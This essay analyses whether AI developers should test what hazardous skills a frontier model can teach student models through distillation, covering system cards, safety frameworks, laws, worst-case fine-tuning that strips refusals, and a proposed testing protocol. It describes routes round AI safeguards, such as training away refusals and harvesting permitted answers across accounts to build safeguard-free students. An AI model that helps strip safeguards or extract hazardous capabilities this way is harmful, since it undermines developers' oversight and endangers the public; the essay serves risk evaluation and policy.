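The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) provides an example of these rules in practice. It reports that Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. In one test, experts gave Astra a web browser's source code and the goal of breaking in, then supervised without offering any ideas. Astra found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack in 29 hours. That version lacked some of the usual protections, but Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours.

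OpenAI also rated Astra High for biological and chemical weapons. It accounted for refusals in two ways. For the most dangerous biological abilities, it tested a "helpful-only" version, trained to comply. For less advanced ones, it tested the ordinary version and counted every refusal as a correct answer. Counting refusals this way raised Astra's score on a set of questions about practical laboratory knowledge from 63 to 90 per cent.

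Counting refusals as correct is a cautious way to rate the teacher because it can only overstate the score. But it doesn't show what Astra knows about the refused questions. Testing the helpful-only version reveals more about the knowledge that might shape Astra's other answers, including those a student could train on.

To guard against theft of Astra's weights, OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model, tightened access to them and set up systems to detect attempts to copy the weights out. It also paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new controls.

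OpenAI released Astra with its strongest cyber functions restricted. It said that advanced security work would be available first to a group of testers and then through Daybreak Blue, a programme for approved defenders. Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests to write an exploit proving that a flaw was real with ordinary access, and 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue. For requests to simulate an attack on a system, the figures were 7.4 and 76.9 per cent.

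These restrictions make some kinds of distillation harder. An ordinary customer who wants working exploits to train a student will collect very few. An approved user could collect many more, although OpenAI checks who these users are and continues to monitor them. But ordinary customers can still buy help with coding and much defensive security work, the kind of work OpenAI used to train students in its cybersecurity experiment.

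OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes someone who splits a harmful project into permitted steps and spreads them across several accounts, sessions or products. A distiller similarly collects thousands of permitted answers, but uses them to train a model that can help with many projects OpenAI never sees. OpenAI's catastrophic scenarios involve attacks carried out with Astra itself, such as a self-spreading exploit, disruption of critical infrastructure or a major intrusion into the financial system.

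The system card reports no experiment in which a student model was trained on Astra's outputs and then tested for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI withheld some details of its safeguards assessment because they could help attackers, so it may have considered the question internally.

One published test comes surprisingly close. In PostTrainBench Lite, Astra receives a small open-weight model, one graphics processor and five hours to make the model better at mathematics, coding or tool use. Astra chooses the training data and methods. OpenAI scores the result as

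$$\text{score} = \frac{S_{\text{trained}} - S_{\text{base}}}{S_{\text{instruct}} - S_{\text{base}}}$$

where $S_{\text{base}}$ is the small model's original performance, $S_{\text{trained}}$ is its performance after Astra has trained it, and $S_{\text{instruct}}$ is the performance of a reference version that has already learned to follow instructions. OpenAI limits the score to between 0 and 1. This has the same form as the gap recovered, except that the reference is another version of the small model instead of the teacher.

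OpenAI already measures how much Astra can improve another model, but it does so to find out whether Astra could speed up AI research, and none of the skills involved is hazardous. The test also measures Astra's judgement as a trainer. An outsider would make the training decisions themselves and might want only Astra's answers, so a low score wouldn't mean that Astra's outputs were poor teaching material.

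### Testing the smaller models

Nineteen days after Astra, OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It didn't say in the system card whether either learned from Astra's outputs, but it tested both for dangerous abilities and rated each separately. Both reached High for cybersecurity but not Critical, so OpenAI used its earlier, less extensive safeguards for them.

| Cybersecurity test | Astra, per cent | Sol, per cent | Luna, per cent |
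|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench Pro | 85.4 | 66.3 | 34.2 |
| ExploitBench, recent flaws only | 31.5 | 5.5 | 0 |

The second row comes from OpenAI's version of ExploitBench, which tests models on flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. The original benchmark had become a poor way to compare the models. Astra scored 100 per cent on it, and OpenAI suspects this was partly because Astra remembered old flaws. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled and used a different one.

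A developer can assess its own students this way without knowing how much they learned from a teacher, because only their final abilities matter. However, Luna's developer skipped the tests for Critical biological abilities because the model had scored below an older one on all the easier tests. This is reasonable if the easier tests measure the relevant skills, but a student can be weak overall and strong in a narrow subject, depending on what its teacher taught it.

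The separate tests also don't help when someone else trains the student. OpenAI can withhold or restrict Sol if it performs too well, but it can't do the same with a model that a customer has trained and published.

### Anthropic's policy

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's policy tied particular safeguards to particular levels of capability. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In February 2026, it replaced this policy with a substantially different version. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, relies more on Risk Reports that set out Anthropic's assessment, on a roadmap of safety goals, and on recommendations for the whole industry.

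Earlier versions told evaluators to assume that attackers might bypass a model's safeguards or steal its weights, and so to test models without safety training. The same reasoning partly supports testing for distillation, which is another way to gain a protected model's abilities. But testing the teacher without its safeguards can't show what a student could do.

Because Anthropic's policy is based on reports, the company can discuss distillation without creating a new threshold or a fixed test. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report. An external reviewer could raise the issue of distillation by asking for the unpublished scores behind Anthropic's claim that it helps models reach dangerous biological and cyber capabilities.

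### What the laws cover

GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. These laws rely heavily on developers to write down their own methods for assessing risk and then follow them. If a company's methods leave out distillation, these laws may not require the company to assess it.

Companies can use the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The table compares the European rules with California's law and the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025.

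| Question | EU AI Act and Code | California's SB 53 | New York's 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test without safeguards? | Evaluators must bring out abilities as well as a realistic attacker could | The developer decides and publishes its approach | The developer must describe its tests, including for modified models |
| Does theft of weights count? | Yes | Yes, for unreleased weights | Yes |
| Does training on outputs count? | The Act mentions models that train other models, but sets no specific test | No specific duty | Yes, if it could produce another frontier model and increase the risk |
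| Must a distilled model meet the rules? | If it uses enough computing power or the Commission designates it | If it uses enough computing power | If it cost enough to train and its developer is large enough |

The New York bill came closest to requiring a test of what a model can pass to its students. It required large developers to describe how they would test whether someone could use a model to create another frontier model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. It also counted a student of a larger frontier model as a frontier model itself if training the student used more than $5 million of computing power.

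Under these provisions, the teacher's developer had to consider what others could make with the model, and a distilled student could be subject to the rules even if it was much cheaper than the teacher.

They still left out many students. The bill defined distillation as supervised learning in which a larger model, or its output, trains a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. This definition would include training on a teacher's text, but probably not reinforcement learning with the teacher as a grader. It would also exclude a student as large as its teacher, although such students did especially well in Bao and colleagues' experiments. A student with one hazardous skill might not have "similar or equivalent" capabilities overall. The duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for frontier models, so a small group distilling its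 first model would have had no duties under the bill.

The distillation clause and the testing requirement may not have survived. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments to bring it closer to California's law, which has neither. The 2025 bill shows how lawmakers could write such a rule, but it may not match what New York now requires.

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, so developers can't avoid the law by dividing training into stages. But a student whose own training stays below the threshold isn't a frontier model under the law, even if its teacher has dangerous capabilities.

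The law covers foreseeable risks that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a frontier model itself doing something dangerous, such as giving expert-level help with a weapon. A teacher that supplied a student's decisive skill could plausibly contribute to the harm the student causes, but a smaller student's help wouldn't clearly meet the second requirement, even if a frontier model had trained it.

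### Counting the teacher's work

The EU also uses computing power to decide which models need the strictest assessment. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Unlike California's rule, the European count explicitly includes the computation used to generate synthetic data. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines explain how to count it, so a developer can't leave out the computation behind a teacher's answers just because another model wrote them.

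In practice, the addition may be small. Running a model takes roughly two operations per token for each parameter in use. Suppose a teacher uses one trillion parameters at a time and writes 400 billion tokens, the upper estimate CNAS cites for the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February. Generating that text would take

$$2 \times 10^{12} \times 4 \times 10^{11} = 8 \times 10^{23}$$

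operations, or 8 per cent of the threshold. So even a large distillation campaign might not bring a student under the strictest rules unless the student's own training used a lot of computing power. Counting the power that originally trained the teacher would change the result, but it would also be hard to divide that cost fairly among all the models that later learned from it.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, taking into account factors such as its abilities, training data and number of users. This power could cover an unusually capable student model, but the Commission would first have to notice the model and gather evidence about what it can do.

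The AI Act also gives the Commission some reason to look at what models can teach other models. One of its recitals, which explain the law's purpose, lists models that train other models among the possible systemic risks. The surrounding text is about models that copy themselves, so lawmakers may have been thinking more of autonomous systems than of customers collecting a model's answers to train their own. A recital doesn't create a duty by itself, but it could support a request that a developer assess distillation as part of its model's wider risks.

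### Washington's approach

The US government has mostly treated distillation as a threat to American companies. The White House memorandum NSTM-4, issued in April 2026, focuses on foreign campaigns to copy American models and on how federal agencies can help developers resist them. It doesn't require developers to test what their models can pass to student models.

That emphasis affects which information the government gets. An agency trying to stop a campaign needs to know who is collecting outputs and how, but one deciding whether a release is safe also needs to know whether a student trained on those outputs would become dangerous. A company could report thoroughly on the collection without ever running the experiment that would test the student.

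Congress is considering broader government powers over AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of them yet law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

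Such a regulator could plausibly require a student experiment before approving a teacher, if the final law gave it enough discretion over the tests. Government evaluators inside a company would also be well placed to run one, because they could compare students trained on the teacher's full reasoning, summaries and ordinary answers. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This liability might not cover a student's actions, because the teacher's developer neither trained the student nor controls what it does.

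### Where neither model is covered

How well the rules work depends on who trains the student. A frontier developer that distils its own model will often have to test the result before release. A large rival that trains a very expensive student on the developer's outputs may have to assess that student under European or Californian law, provided the rival operates there. The teacher's developer may have no specific duty to assess what the rival gained, but where those laws apply, the rival has to examine a model that combines its own abilities with those learned from the teacher.

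Coverage is weakest for a small group that fine-tunes an existing open-weight model. Suppose the model has 70 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the original run used about $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, below both the European and Californian thresholds. If the group then trains the model on 10,000 answers from a frontier model, each 1,000 tokens long, it adds only about $4.2 \times 10^{18}$ operations.

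Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This group would need to do about 500,000 times as much training to reach that threshold. It could therefore substantially change one hazardous skill while staying far below the threshold.

The group might never publish the student either, so a rule that applies only from public release wouldn't cover it. Criminal law could still punish an attempt to make a weapon or attack a computer system, but no one would have had to test the student beforehand. Any testing by the open-weight model's developer would have happened before the model learned from the teacher, and the teacher's developer would have tested the teacher rather than the student.

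## How could a developer measure what its model can teach?

A developer could measure what its model can teach by training other models on its outputs before release and testing those models for dangerous abilities. The nearest public precedent is OpenAI's testing of its open-weight model gpt-oss. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared the result with other models. A test of teaching could use much of the same method, but the developer would train a student model instead of the model it plans to release.

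### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it, so testing only the released version misses what an attacker could turn it into. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to imitate an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

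OpenAI researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the larger gpt-oss model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version on biology tasks, in which it could use a web browser, and another on 264 hacking exercises. For comparison, they tested three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already rated below its High threshold.

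The biology version scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and below it on the other three. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model. Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser.

Cybersecurity training raised the model's scores on professional-level exercises by less than the margin of error, and they stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The trained model mostly failed for reasons unrelated to security, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach too early.

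Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available in open-weight models, and the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. They acknowledge that their training data were small and incomplete, that their agents used simple tools, and that some confidence intervals were several points wide. They also didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with those and overstated how much gpt-oss added to the risk. Overstating the added risk is the safer error when deciding whether to release a model.

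METR (2025) reviewed the method under a non-disclosure agreement and could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. It made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI counted nine as adopted and METR counted eight. The review prompted OpenAI to recheck its test on laboratory protocols, an early version of which had overstated models' scores, and to rerun every model on a corrected version.

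OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for High biological capability in advance, but it didn't disclose them, so outsiders can't tell how close the fine-tuned model came to them. The study also left out better-funded groups, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes it.

As a small distillation experiment within the study, Wallace and colleagues collected successful solutions to hacking exercises from an internal predecessor of o3 and trained gpt-oss on them. gpt-oss didn't improve, even when they first had it put the solutions into its own words. This is weak evidence that hacking skill is hard to teach, because gpt-oss already had extensive training as an agent and there were few exercises. In OpenAI's 2026 cybersecurity experiment, which used a much stronger teacher, the kind of reasoning a student trained on made a clear difference.

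### A framework for open-weight releases

Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the company behind GLM-5.3, recommend worst-case fine-tuning as standard practice. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that the developer of a closed model can assess the system as it will run, with its safeguards, while the developer of an open-weight model must assess what a well-resourced group could extract from it by fine-tuning. The most capable attackers matter even if they are few, because one of them can remove the safeguards and publish the result for everyone.

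The framework combines this worst-case analysis with a comparison against existing models to estimate the marginal risk. Developers should repeat the affected tests after any material change to a model's training, design, tools or form of release. They should also review the total risk from time to time, because small increases can add up to a large one. As an example of cautious release, Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3, which Z.AI gave to vetted security partners before offering wider access and finally publishing the weights. This account comes from Z.AI itself, and the framework contains no new experiments.

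Practice falls far short of such recommendations. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's proposed evaluation standards, and most met none.

### How a test of teaching differs

OpenAI's study and the framework both concern the model that the developer wants to release. In a test of teaching, the developer keeps that model's weights private and unchanged, and retrains models that anyone can already download.

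The result therefore depends on which of the teacher's answers reach customers. A teacher could be far above a capability threshold and still teach little if its safeguards block the useful answers or the available students can't learn from them. Worst-case fine-tuning of the teacher wouldn't reveal this, since it measures everything the weights can do.

Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with models that differed from it in size, design and training. A test of teaching can instead compare several copies of one student that differ only in their training data, which makes it much easier to tell what caused a difference in their scores.

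### A protocol

There appears to be no complete published protocol for testing what a model can teach. The steps below combine OpenAI's method, the chemistry study's controls and recommendations from research on distillation.

The developer first decides what the imagined outsider can get from the teacher: final answers, summaries of its reasoning, full reasoning traces or grades for the student's own work. Answers and summaries represent what ordinary customers can get, while a test with full traces shows what would happen if the protection on those traces failed. The developer also sets limits on requests, questions and interface features, which Libon and colleagues want every test of a distillation defence to state. They don't count the outsider's own computing toward those limits, because the teacher's developer can't restrict it.

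The developer should write these assumptions down before seeing any results. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, compares this to the analysis plans that medical researchers fix before a trial. The developer's plan would cover the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. Without a written plan, a developer that dislikes a result could decide afterwards that the attacker was unrealistic.

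Two or three open-weight students of different sizes and families are better than one, since the four students in the chemistry study gained quite different amounts. At least one should be among the strongest that the imagined outsider could afford to train. The developer should remove the students' refusals before measuring their starting scores. Before fine-tuning, gpt-oss scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer, and taking that zero as its starting ability would greatly overestimate what it later learned.

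The developer's most capable model may not be its best teacher. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) reports that models with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters often taught several students less well than a 32-billion-parameter model did. It found no simple rule for choosing a teacher by size or model family. A developer that sells several models should therefore consider testing all of them.

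The developer should train each student on several amounts of data to see whether more would still help. In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), increasing the training set from 16,500 to 88,900 examples raised one student's average accuracy from 71.8 to 79.7 per cent, but the last two increases in data added only 0.3 and 0.4 points. If a student's score is still rising steeply at the largest amount tested, the developer has not found the limit of what the teacher can teach.

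The teacher should write the training data with its ordinary safeguards on, since a real customer would face them. Every copy of a student then goes through the same training, including any reinforcement learning, and the developer spends equal effort finding good settings for each copy.

As controls, the developer should train three more copies of each student on human-written text, the student's own answers, and answers from the best publicly available model, respectively. The first two controls follow the chemistry study. Like Kaunismaa and colleagues, the developer should keep the training sets similar in size and the answers similar in length. The copy trained on the best public model matters most for a release decision, because an outsider could make that student whether or not the developer released anything.

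The developer should test students on harmless proxy tasks that need the same skills as the hazardous ones and that the students haven't trained on. One overall score isn't enough. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues for choosing tests according to what the student will do. For a coding agent, that means testing whether it recovers from failed attempts and copes with unclear instructions, among other things, as well as whether it finishes the task.

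The developer should repeat each training run with several random seeds, which determine chance elements such as the order of the data. Afterwards, it should delete the students or guard them as closely as its most dangerous models, because a successful test produces a model that has hazardous skills and doesn't refuse requests, and the training data could be used to make another. OpenAI kept the weights of its fine-tuned gpt-oss models private for this study.

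### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer tests one student on a set of proxy tasks. The teacher, with its refusals removed, scores 80.

| Student's training data | Score | Gap recovered, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 |
| Its own answers | 23 | 5 |
| Human-written text | 26 | 10 |
| Answers from the best public model | 38 | 30 |
| Answers from the new teacher | 50 | 50 |

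The student's score rises by 30 points with the new teacher's answers, closing half of the 60-point gap. But an outsider could already gain 18 of those points from the public model. The new teacher's own contribution is

$$\frac{S_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{public}}}{T - S_0} = \frac{50-38}{80-20} = 20\%$$

where $S_{\text{new}}$ and $S_{\text{public}}$ are the student's scores after training on each model's answers, $S_0$ is its original score and $T$ is the teacher's score. The new teacher therefore adds 20 percentage points to the gap recovered, or 12 points to the score itself.

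Both figures depend on averages over several runs. Suppose three runs with the new teacher scored 44, 50 and 56, and three with the public model scored 36, 38 and 40. The averages are still 50 and 38, but a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 25 points, so the new teacher might add nothing. With ten runs per teacher and the same spread, the interval would narrow to about 8 to 16 points. Three runs, a common number in distillation research, can be too few to detect even a large effect.

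### What can mislead

The most common error is likely to be training the students too weakly, which makes the teacher look safer than it is. *The Distillation Game* found that when a teacher's answers had been altered to hinder distillation, having students concentrate on the most useful examples, rather than weight all examples equally, raised their accuracy by roughly half. Leaving out reinforcement learning could matter even more, given how much reinforcement learning raised scores in OpenAI's cybersecurity experiment. A developer should therefore treat its result as a lower bound on what the teacher can teach.

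Choosing when to stop training is another source of error. Some of the student models that Bao and colleagues trained reached their best accuracy partway through and then got worse, so a test at the end would have understated what they learned. Picking the version that scores highest on the final test overstates what a student learned, because the highest score is partly luck. Wallace and colleagues avoided this in their cybersecurity work by using a separate set of exercises to decide when to stop.

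Results also go out of date. An outsider can save a teacher's answers and use them a year later to train an open-weight model much better than the one the developer tested. Kaunismaa and colleagues recommend frequent reassessment because newer teachers keep producing stronger students, and the same argument applies to newer students. The developer could keep its training sets and rerun the test whenever a clearly stronger open-weight model appears.

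A change to the interface is another reason to repeat the test. Libon and colleagues point out that many companies once gave customers token probabilities and later restricted them, and that Anthropic stopped letting customers write the opening words of Claude's responses starting with Opus 4.6. A developer that adds a feature like these could make an earlier result obsolete without changing the model.

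Changing how much reasoning a student is allowed to do can reverse the result of a comparison, as it did on ExploitBench in OpenAI's cybersecurity experiment. The developer should test students at several reasoning budgets, including one as large as a determined attacker could pay for, and report all the results.

Contaminated benchmarks usually make a student look more capable than it is. If the teacher has memorised a public test, its answers may pass on the solutions without the skill. Wallace and colleagues guarded against contamination by blocking websites that held solutions to their hacking exercises and, for one biology test, by having experts write down laboratory protocols that were not available online. A developer could also search each training set for overlap with the test questions.

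Small measured differences between teachers are especially hard to trust. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* reports that a student's average accuracy went from 80.6 to 81.0 per cent when a newer DeepSeek teacher replaced an older one, in single runs with the same seed. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

### What it would cost

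Fine-tuning the students on ordinary answers takes little compute by a frontier developer's standards. Training a 70-billion-parameter student on 10 million tokens, about as much text as the chemistry study used, takes about $4.2 \times 10^{18}$ operations. A chip that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second would finish in just under three hours.

A full test with three students of that size, four sets of training data, three amounts of data and three seeds takes 108 runs. Even if every run used the full 10 million tokens, the test would need about 315 chip-hours, or around $1,000 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. Ten seeds would raise this to about $3,000. Real training is less efficient than this estimate assumes, and the developer would also pay for failed attempts and staff time.

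Reasoning traces cost more than ordinary answers because they are longer. *Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) puts them at 5 to 20 times the length, which could raise the cost of the 108 runs to about $19,000. The paper also found that training on a mix of a quarter to a half reasoning traces, and the rest ordinary answers, kept most of the accuracy gain at a much lower cost.

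Testing the students may take more compute than fine-tuning them. A student that writes 500,000 tokens on each of 100 tasks produces 50 million tokens. At two operations per parameter for each token, that takes about $7 \times 10^{18}$ operations, more than training the student on 10 million tokens. Reinforcement learning adds a similar amount of compute many times over, because the student has to attempt each training task repeatedly. The budget of a million dollars or more that Wallace and colleagues allowed their imagined attacker is probably a better guide to the cost of a thorough test than the cost of fine-tuning alone.

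A frontier developer has the resources to test what a major release can teach. Testing every small update, or every open-weight model that might serve as a student, would be much harder. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identifies the computation needed for fine-tuning as an obstacle to evaluating many models.

### Cheaper forecasts

Scaling laws could reduce the number of students a developer has to train. Bao and colleagues' formula predicted their largest students' accuracy well, although the average error grew to 1.7 points when they left each model size out of the fit in turn. Such a formula would be most useful for students that don't exist yet, because a developer could fit it to students of three sizes and estimate how much a larger one would learn from the same teacher. However, the developer would have to refit it for skills other than mathematics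 and for students trained on text alone.

In all 25 of Bao and colleagues' training runs, accuracy at first rose almost linearly with a measure of how far the student had moved from its original behaviour. Later, some students kept improving slowly while others levelled off or got worse. A developer can therefore also use the early slope to estimate how quickly a student is learning, but not to predict its final accuracy.

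Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *In Good GRACEs*, developed a way to rank teachers without training the student at all. They take a small sample $D$ of a teacher's answers and compute the student's gradient for each one, which is the change in parameters that the answer calls for. They then split the sample into $C$ parts and calculate

$$\text{GRACE}(D) = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\hat{\Sigma}(D_{-i})^{-1}\,\Sigma(D_i)\right)$$

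$\Sigma(D_i)$ describes the size and direction of the gradients in part $i$, and $\hat{\Sigma}(D_{-i})$ describes how the gradients in the other parts are spread across directions. A low score suggests a good teacher. If 80 per cent of that spread lies in one direction and 20 per cent in another, a gradient of length 1 adds about $1/0.8 = 1.25$ to the total in the common direction and $1/0.2 = 5$ in the rare one. A teacher therefore gets a low score if its answers produce small gradients in directions that are common among its other answers.

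Panigrahi and colleagues tested the score on 15 teachers and small students with 1 to 3 billion parameters. When calculated from a sample one-sixtieth the size of the full training set, the score ranked the teachers in nearly the same order as their students' final accuracy in mathematics did, with a rank correlation of up to 0.86. In the best case, the teacher selected by the score produced a student 7.4 per cent better than the best-performing teacher did.

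The score needs no test questions, which helps when the questions themselves might be hazardous. But without test questions, it can't show what a student could do after training. A developer could use the score to decide which of its models, and which kinds of output, to include in a full experiment, but would still have to train and test students to learn whether any acquired a dangerous skill.

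## Should the result count in the decision to release a teacher?

The result should count when a teacher is near or above a capability threshold, because the developer's other tests then can't show whether a student could become dangerous. For a teacher far below every threshold, the result would rarely change the decision. Few people have debated this question directly. Most published arguments concern open-weight models, competition between developers or the policing of distillation, and not all apply equally well to teaching.

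### The case for counting it

A company can quickly withdraw a closed model by switching off access. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts this with open-weight models, which nobody can effectively withdraw after release. But a closed model's answers are as hard to recall as downloaded weights. If a developer learns in March that the model it released in January is a dangerous teacher, it can stop selling new answers, but customers keep the old ones and can pass them on. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes buying other people's conversations as a route that remains hard to block.

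Collection can also begin almost as soon as a teacher is released. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites Anthropic's evidence that MiniMax turned to a new model within 24 hours of its release. A test that starts after release would come too late to affect that first collection. Before release, only the developer and anyone it gives early access, such as a government institute, can run the test.

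The Frontier Model Forum's main safety concern about distillation is that a student trained on a teacher's answers doesn't inherit the teacher's safeguards. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, add that companies may invest less in safeguards if others can routinely obtain the same abilities without them.

The student models that Kaunismaa and colleagues trained did not match frontier models. But they argue that if a frontier model far exceeds a dangerous threshold, someone could use its harmless answers to train an open-weight model past the same threshold. This is the conclusion that matters most for a release decision, and a developer could check the prediction before each release.

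### Does the teacher's score already set the limit?

A developer could reply that it has already tested the worst case. If a student can't be more capable than its teacher, then testing the teacher without its safeguards covers every possible student. Nobody appears to have published this objection in full, but *Guardrails Under Test*, a commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy at West Point, contains its main premise, that a model's capability sets the upper limit of the threat and how readily it complies with requests determines what happens within that limit.

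The objection amounts to the claim that

$$S_{\text{after}} \le \max(S_{\text{before}},\, T)$$

where $S_{\text{before}}$ and $S_{\text{after}}$ are the student's scores before and after training and $T$ is the teacher's score without safeguards. If both the teacher and the untrained student are below a threshold, the trained student must be below it too. This is a good rule of thumb when a student only imitates one teacher and the evaluators have measured that teacher accurately.

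A round of testing gives only a lower bound on a teacher's abilities, so the teacher's score can't serve as an upper limit for its students. A safety margin helps, but the rule can fail in other ways even if the score is exact.

A student can learn from several teachers. Suppose a hazardous project requires a score of 70 in both planning and troubleshooting. One teacher scores 80 in planning and 40 in troubleshooting, and another scores 40 and 80. Neither teacher meets the requirement alone, but a student that learns planning from one and troubleshooting from the other might score 72 in both. Someone could also consult the two teachers side by side, but their safeguards would hinder this, while the student would have no safeguards.

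Further training can also make a student more capable than its teacher. Reinforcement learning works only if the student sometimes succeeds, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. Suppose a student gets 16 attempts at each task. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 1.6 per cent chance of solving a given task at least once. If a teacher's examples raise its success rate to one in 20, that chance rises to 56 per cent. The student can then learn from its own successes, and the teacher's score no longer limits how capable it can become. In OpenAI's cybersecurity experiment, most of one student's improvement came during reinforcement learning.

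The rule is least useful when the teacher is above the threshold and the developer relies on safeguards to justify releasing it. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that companies should publish results both with and without safeguards, because either can mislead alone. But even both results together are not enough to judge what the model can teach. Suppose the threshold is 60, and a teacher scores 85 without safeguards and 5 with them. An open-weight student that starts at 30 might score 38 or 64 after training on the answers the safeguards allow, and the developer can't tell which from the teacher's two scores.

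So the upper-limit argument is a good reason to skip the test for weak teachers, but not for a model such as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released with restrictions after rating it Critical for cybersecurity.

### What if other models can already teach the same skill?

If a student can learn as much from a model already on the market, withholding a new teacher may achieve little. Developers already reason this way about direct misuse. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks took competitors' models into account. OpenAI's framework, for example, lets the company weaken its safeguards if a rival has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase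 the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

The objection has some merit. Zhang notes that gpt-oss came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge in 2025. When open-weight models are that close, a closed teacher may add little.

According to Williams and colleagues, weaker safeguards at one company leave the risk of misuse unchanged only if three conditions hold: malicious users know about the riskier model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing by using both models together. Williams and colleagues doubt that these conditions hold for direct misuse, and they don't discuss distillation. A large distiller probably meets the first two better than an ordinary criminal, as Zhipu's reported move to less protected American models suggests. But the third is especially unlikely to hold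 for distillation, because a trainer can combine the answers of many teachers in one student.

Small additions can also accumulate. Suppose the best available student is an open-weight model that scores 20, the threshold is 60, and developers accept any new teacher that raises the best available student's score by no more than 5 points. Eight releases could each pass this test and together raise the best score to 60. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which the total risk grows unnoticed because the baseline keeps moving. An online essay, *marginal risk is bs*, dismisses the idea of marginal risk as an excuse to keep building dangerous systems.

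That goes too far, since a developer needs to know whether withholding its model would make any difference. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* offers a better remedy, in which developers state whether they compare a model with today's most dangerous models or with a world that has no modern AI. For teaching, a developer could report the student's gain over a student of the best public teacher, its gain over a student trained at a fixed earlier date, and its absolute score. The first figure shows what this release adds. The other two show whether the combined effect of many releases has become dangerous.

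Distillation creates a further problem because students can become part of the baseline, including under Google's framework. Wildeford and Bearman warn that American developers could then take more risks. A developer could partly avoid this by not counting students of its own models as independent alternatives. Nobody appears to have proposed such a rule, and it would be hard to apply when a student's origin is disputed.

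### Who should bear responsibility?

Someone who trains a student chooses its data, knows its purpose and can test the finished model. The teacher's developer may know none of this. Existing rules therefore mostly put the duty to test on whoever trains or releases the student, and Tse and colleagues take a similar approach to open weights. They want open-weight developers to set more conservative capability triggers than closed-model developers, because open-weight developers can't add controls after release.

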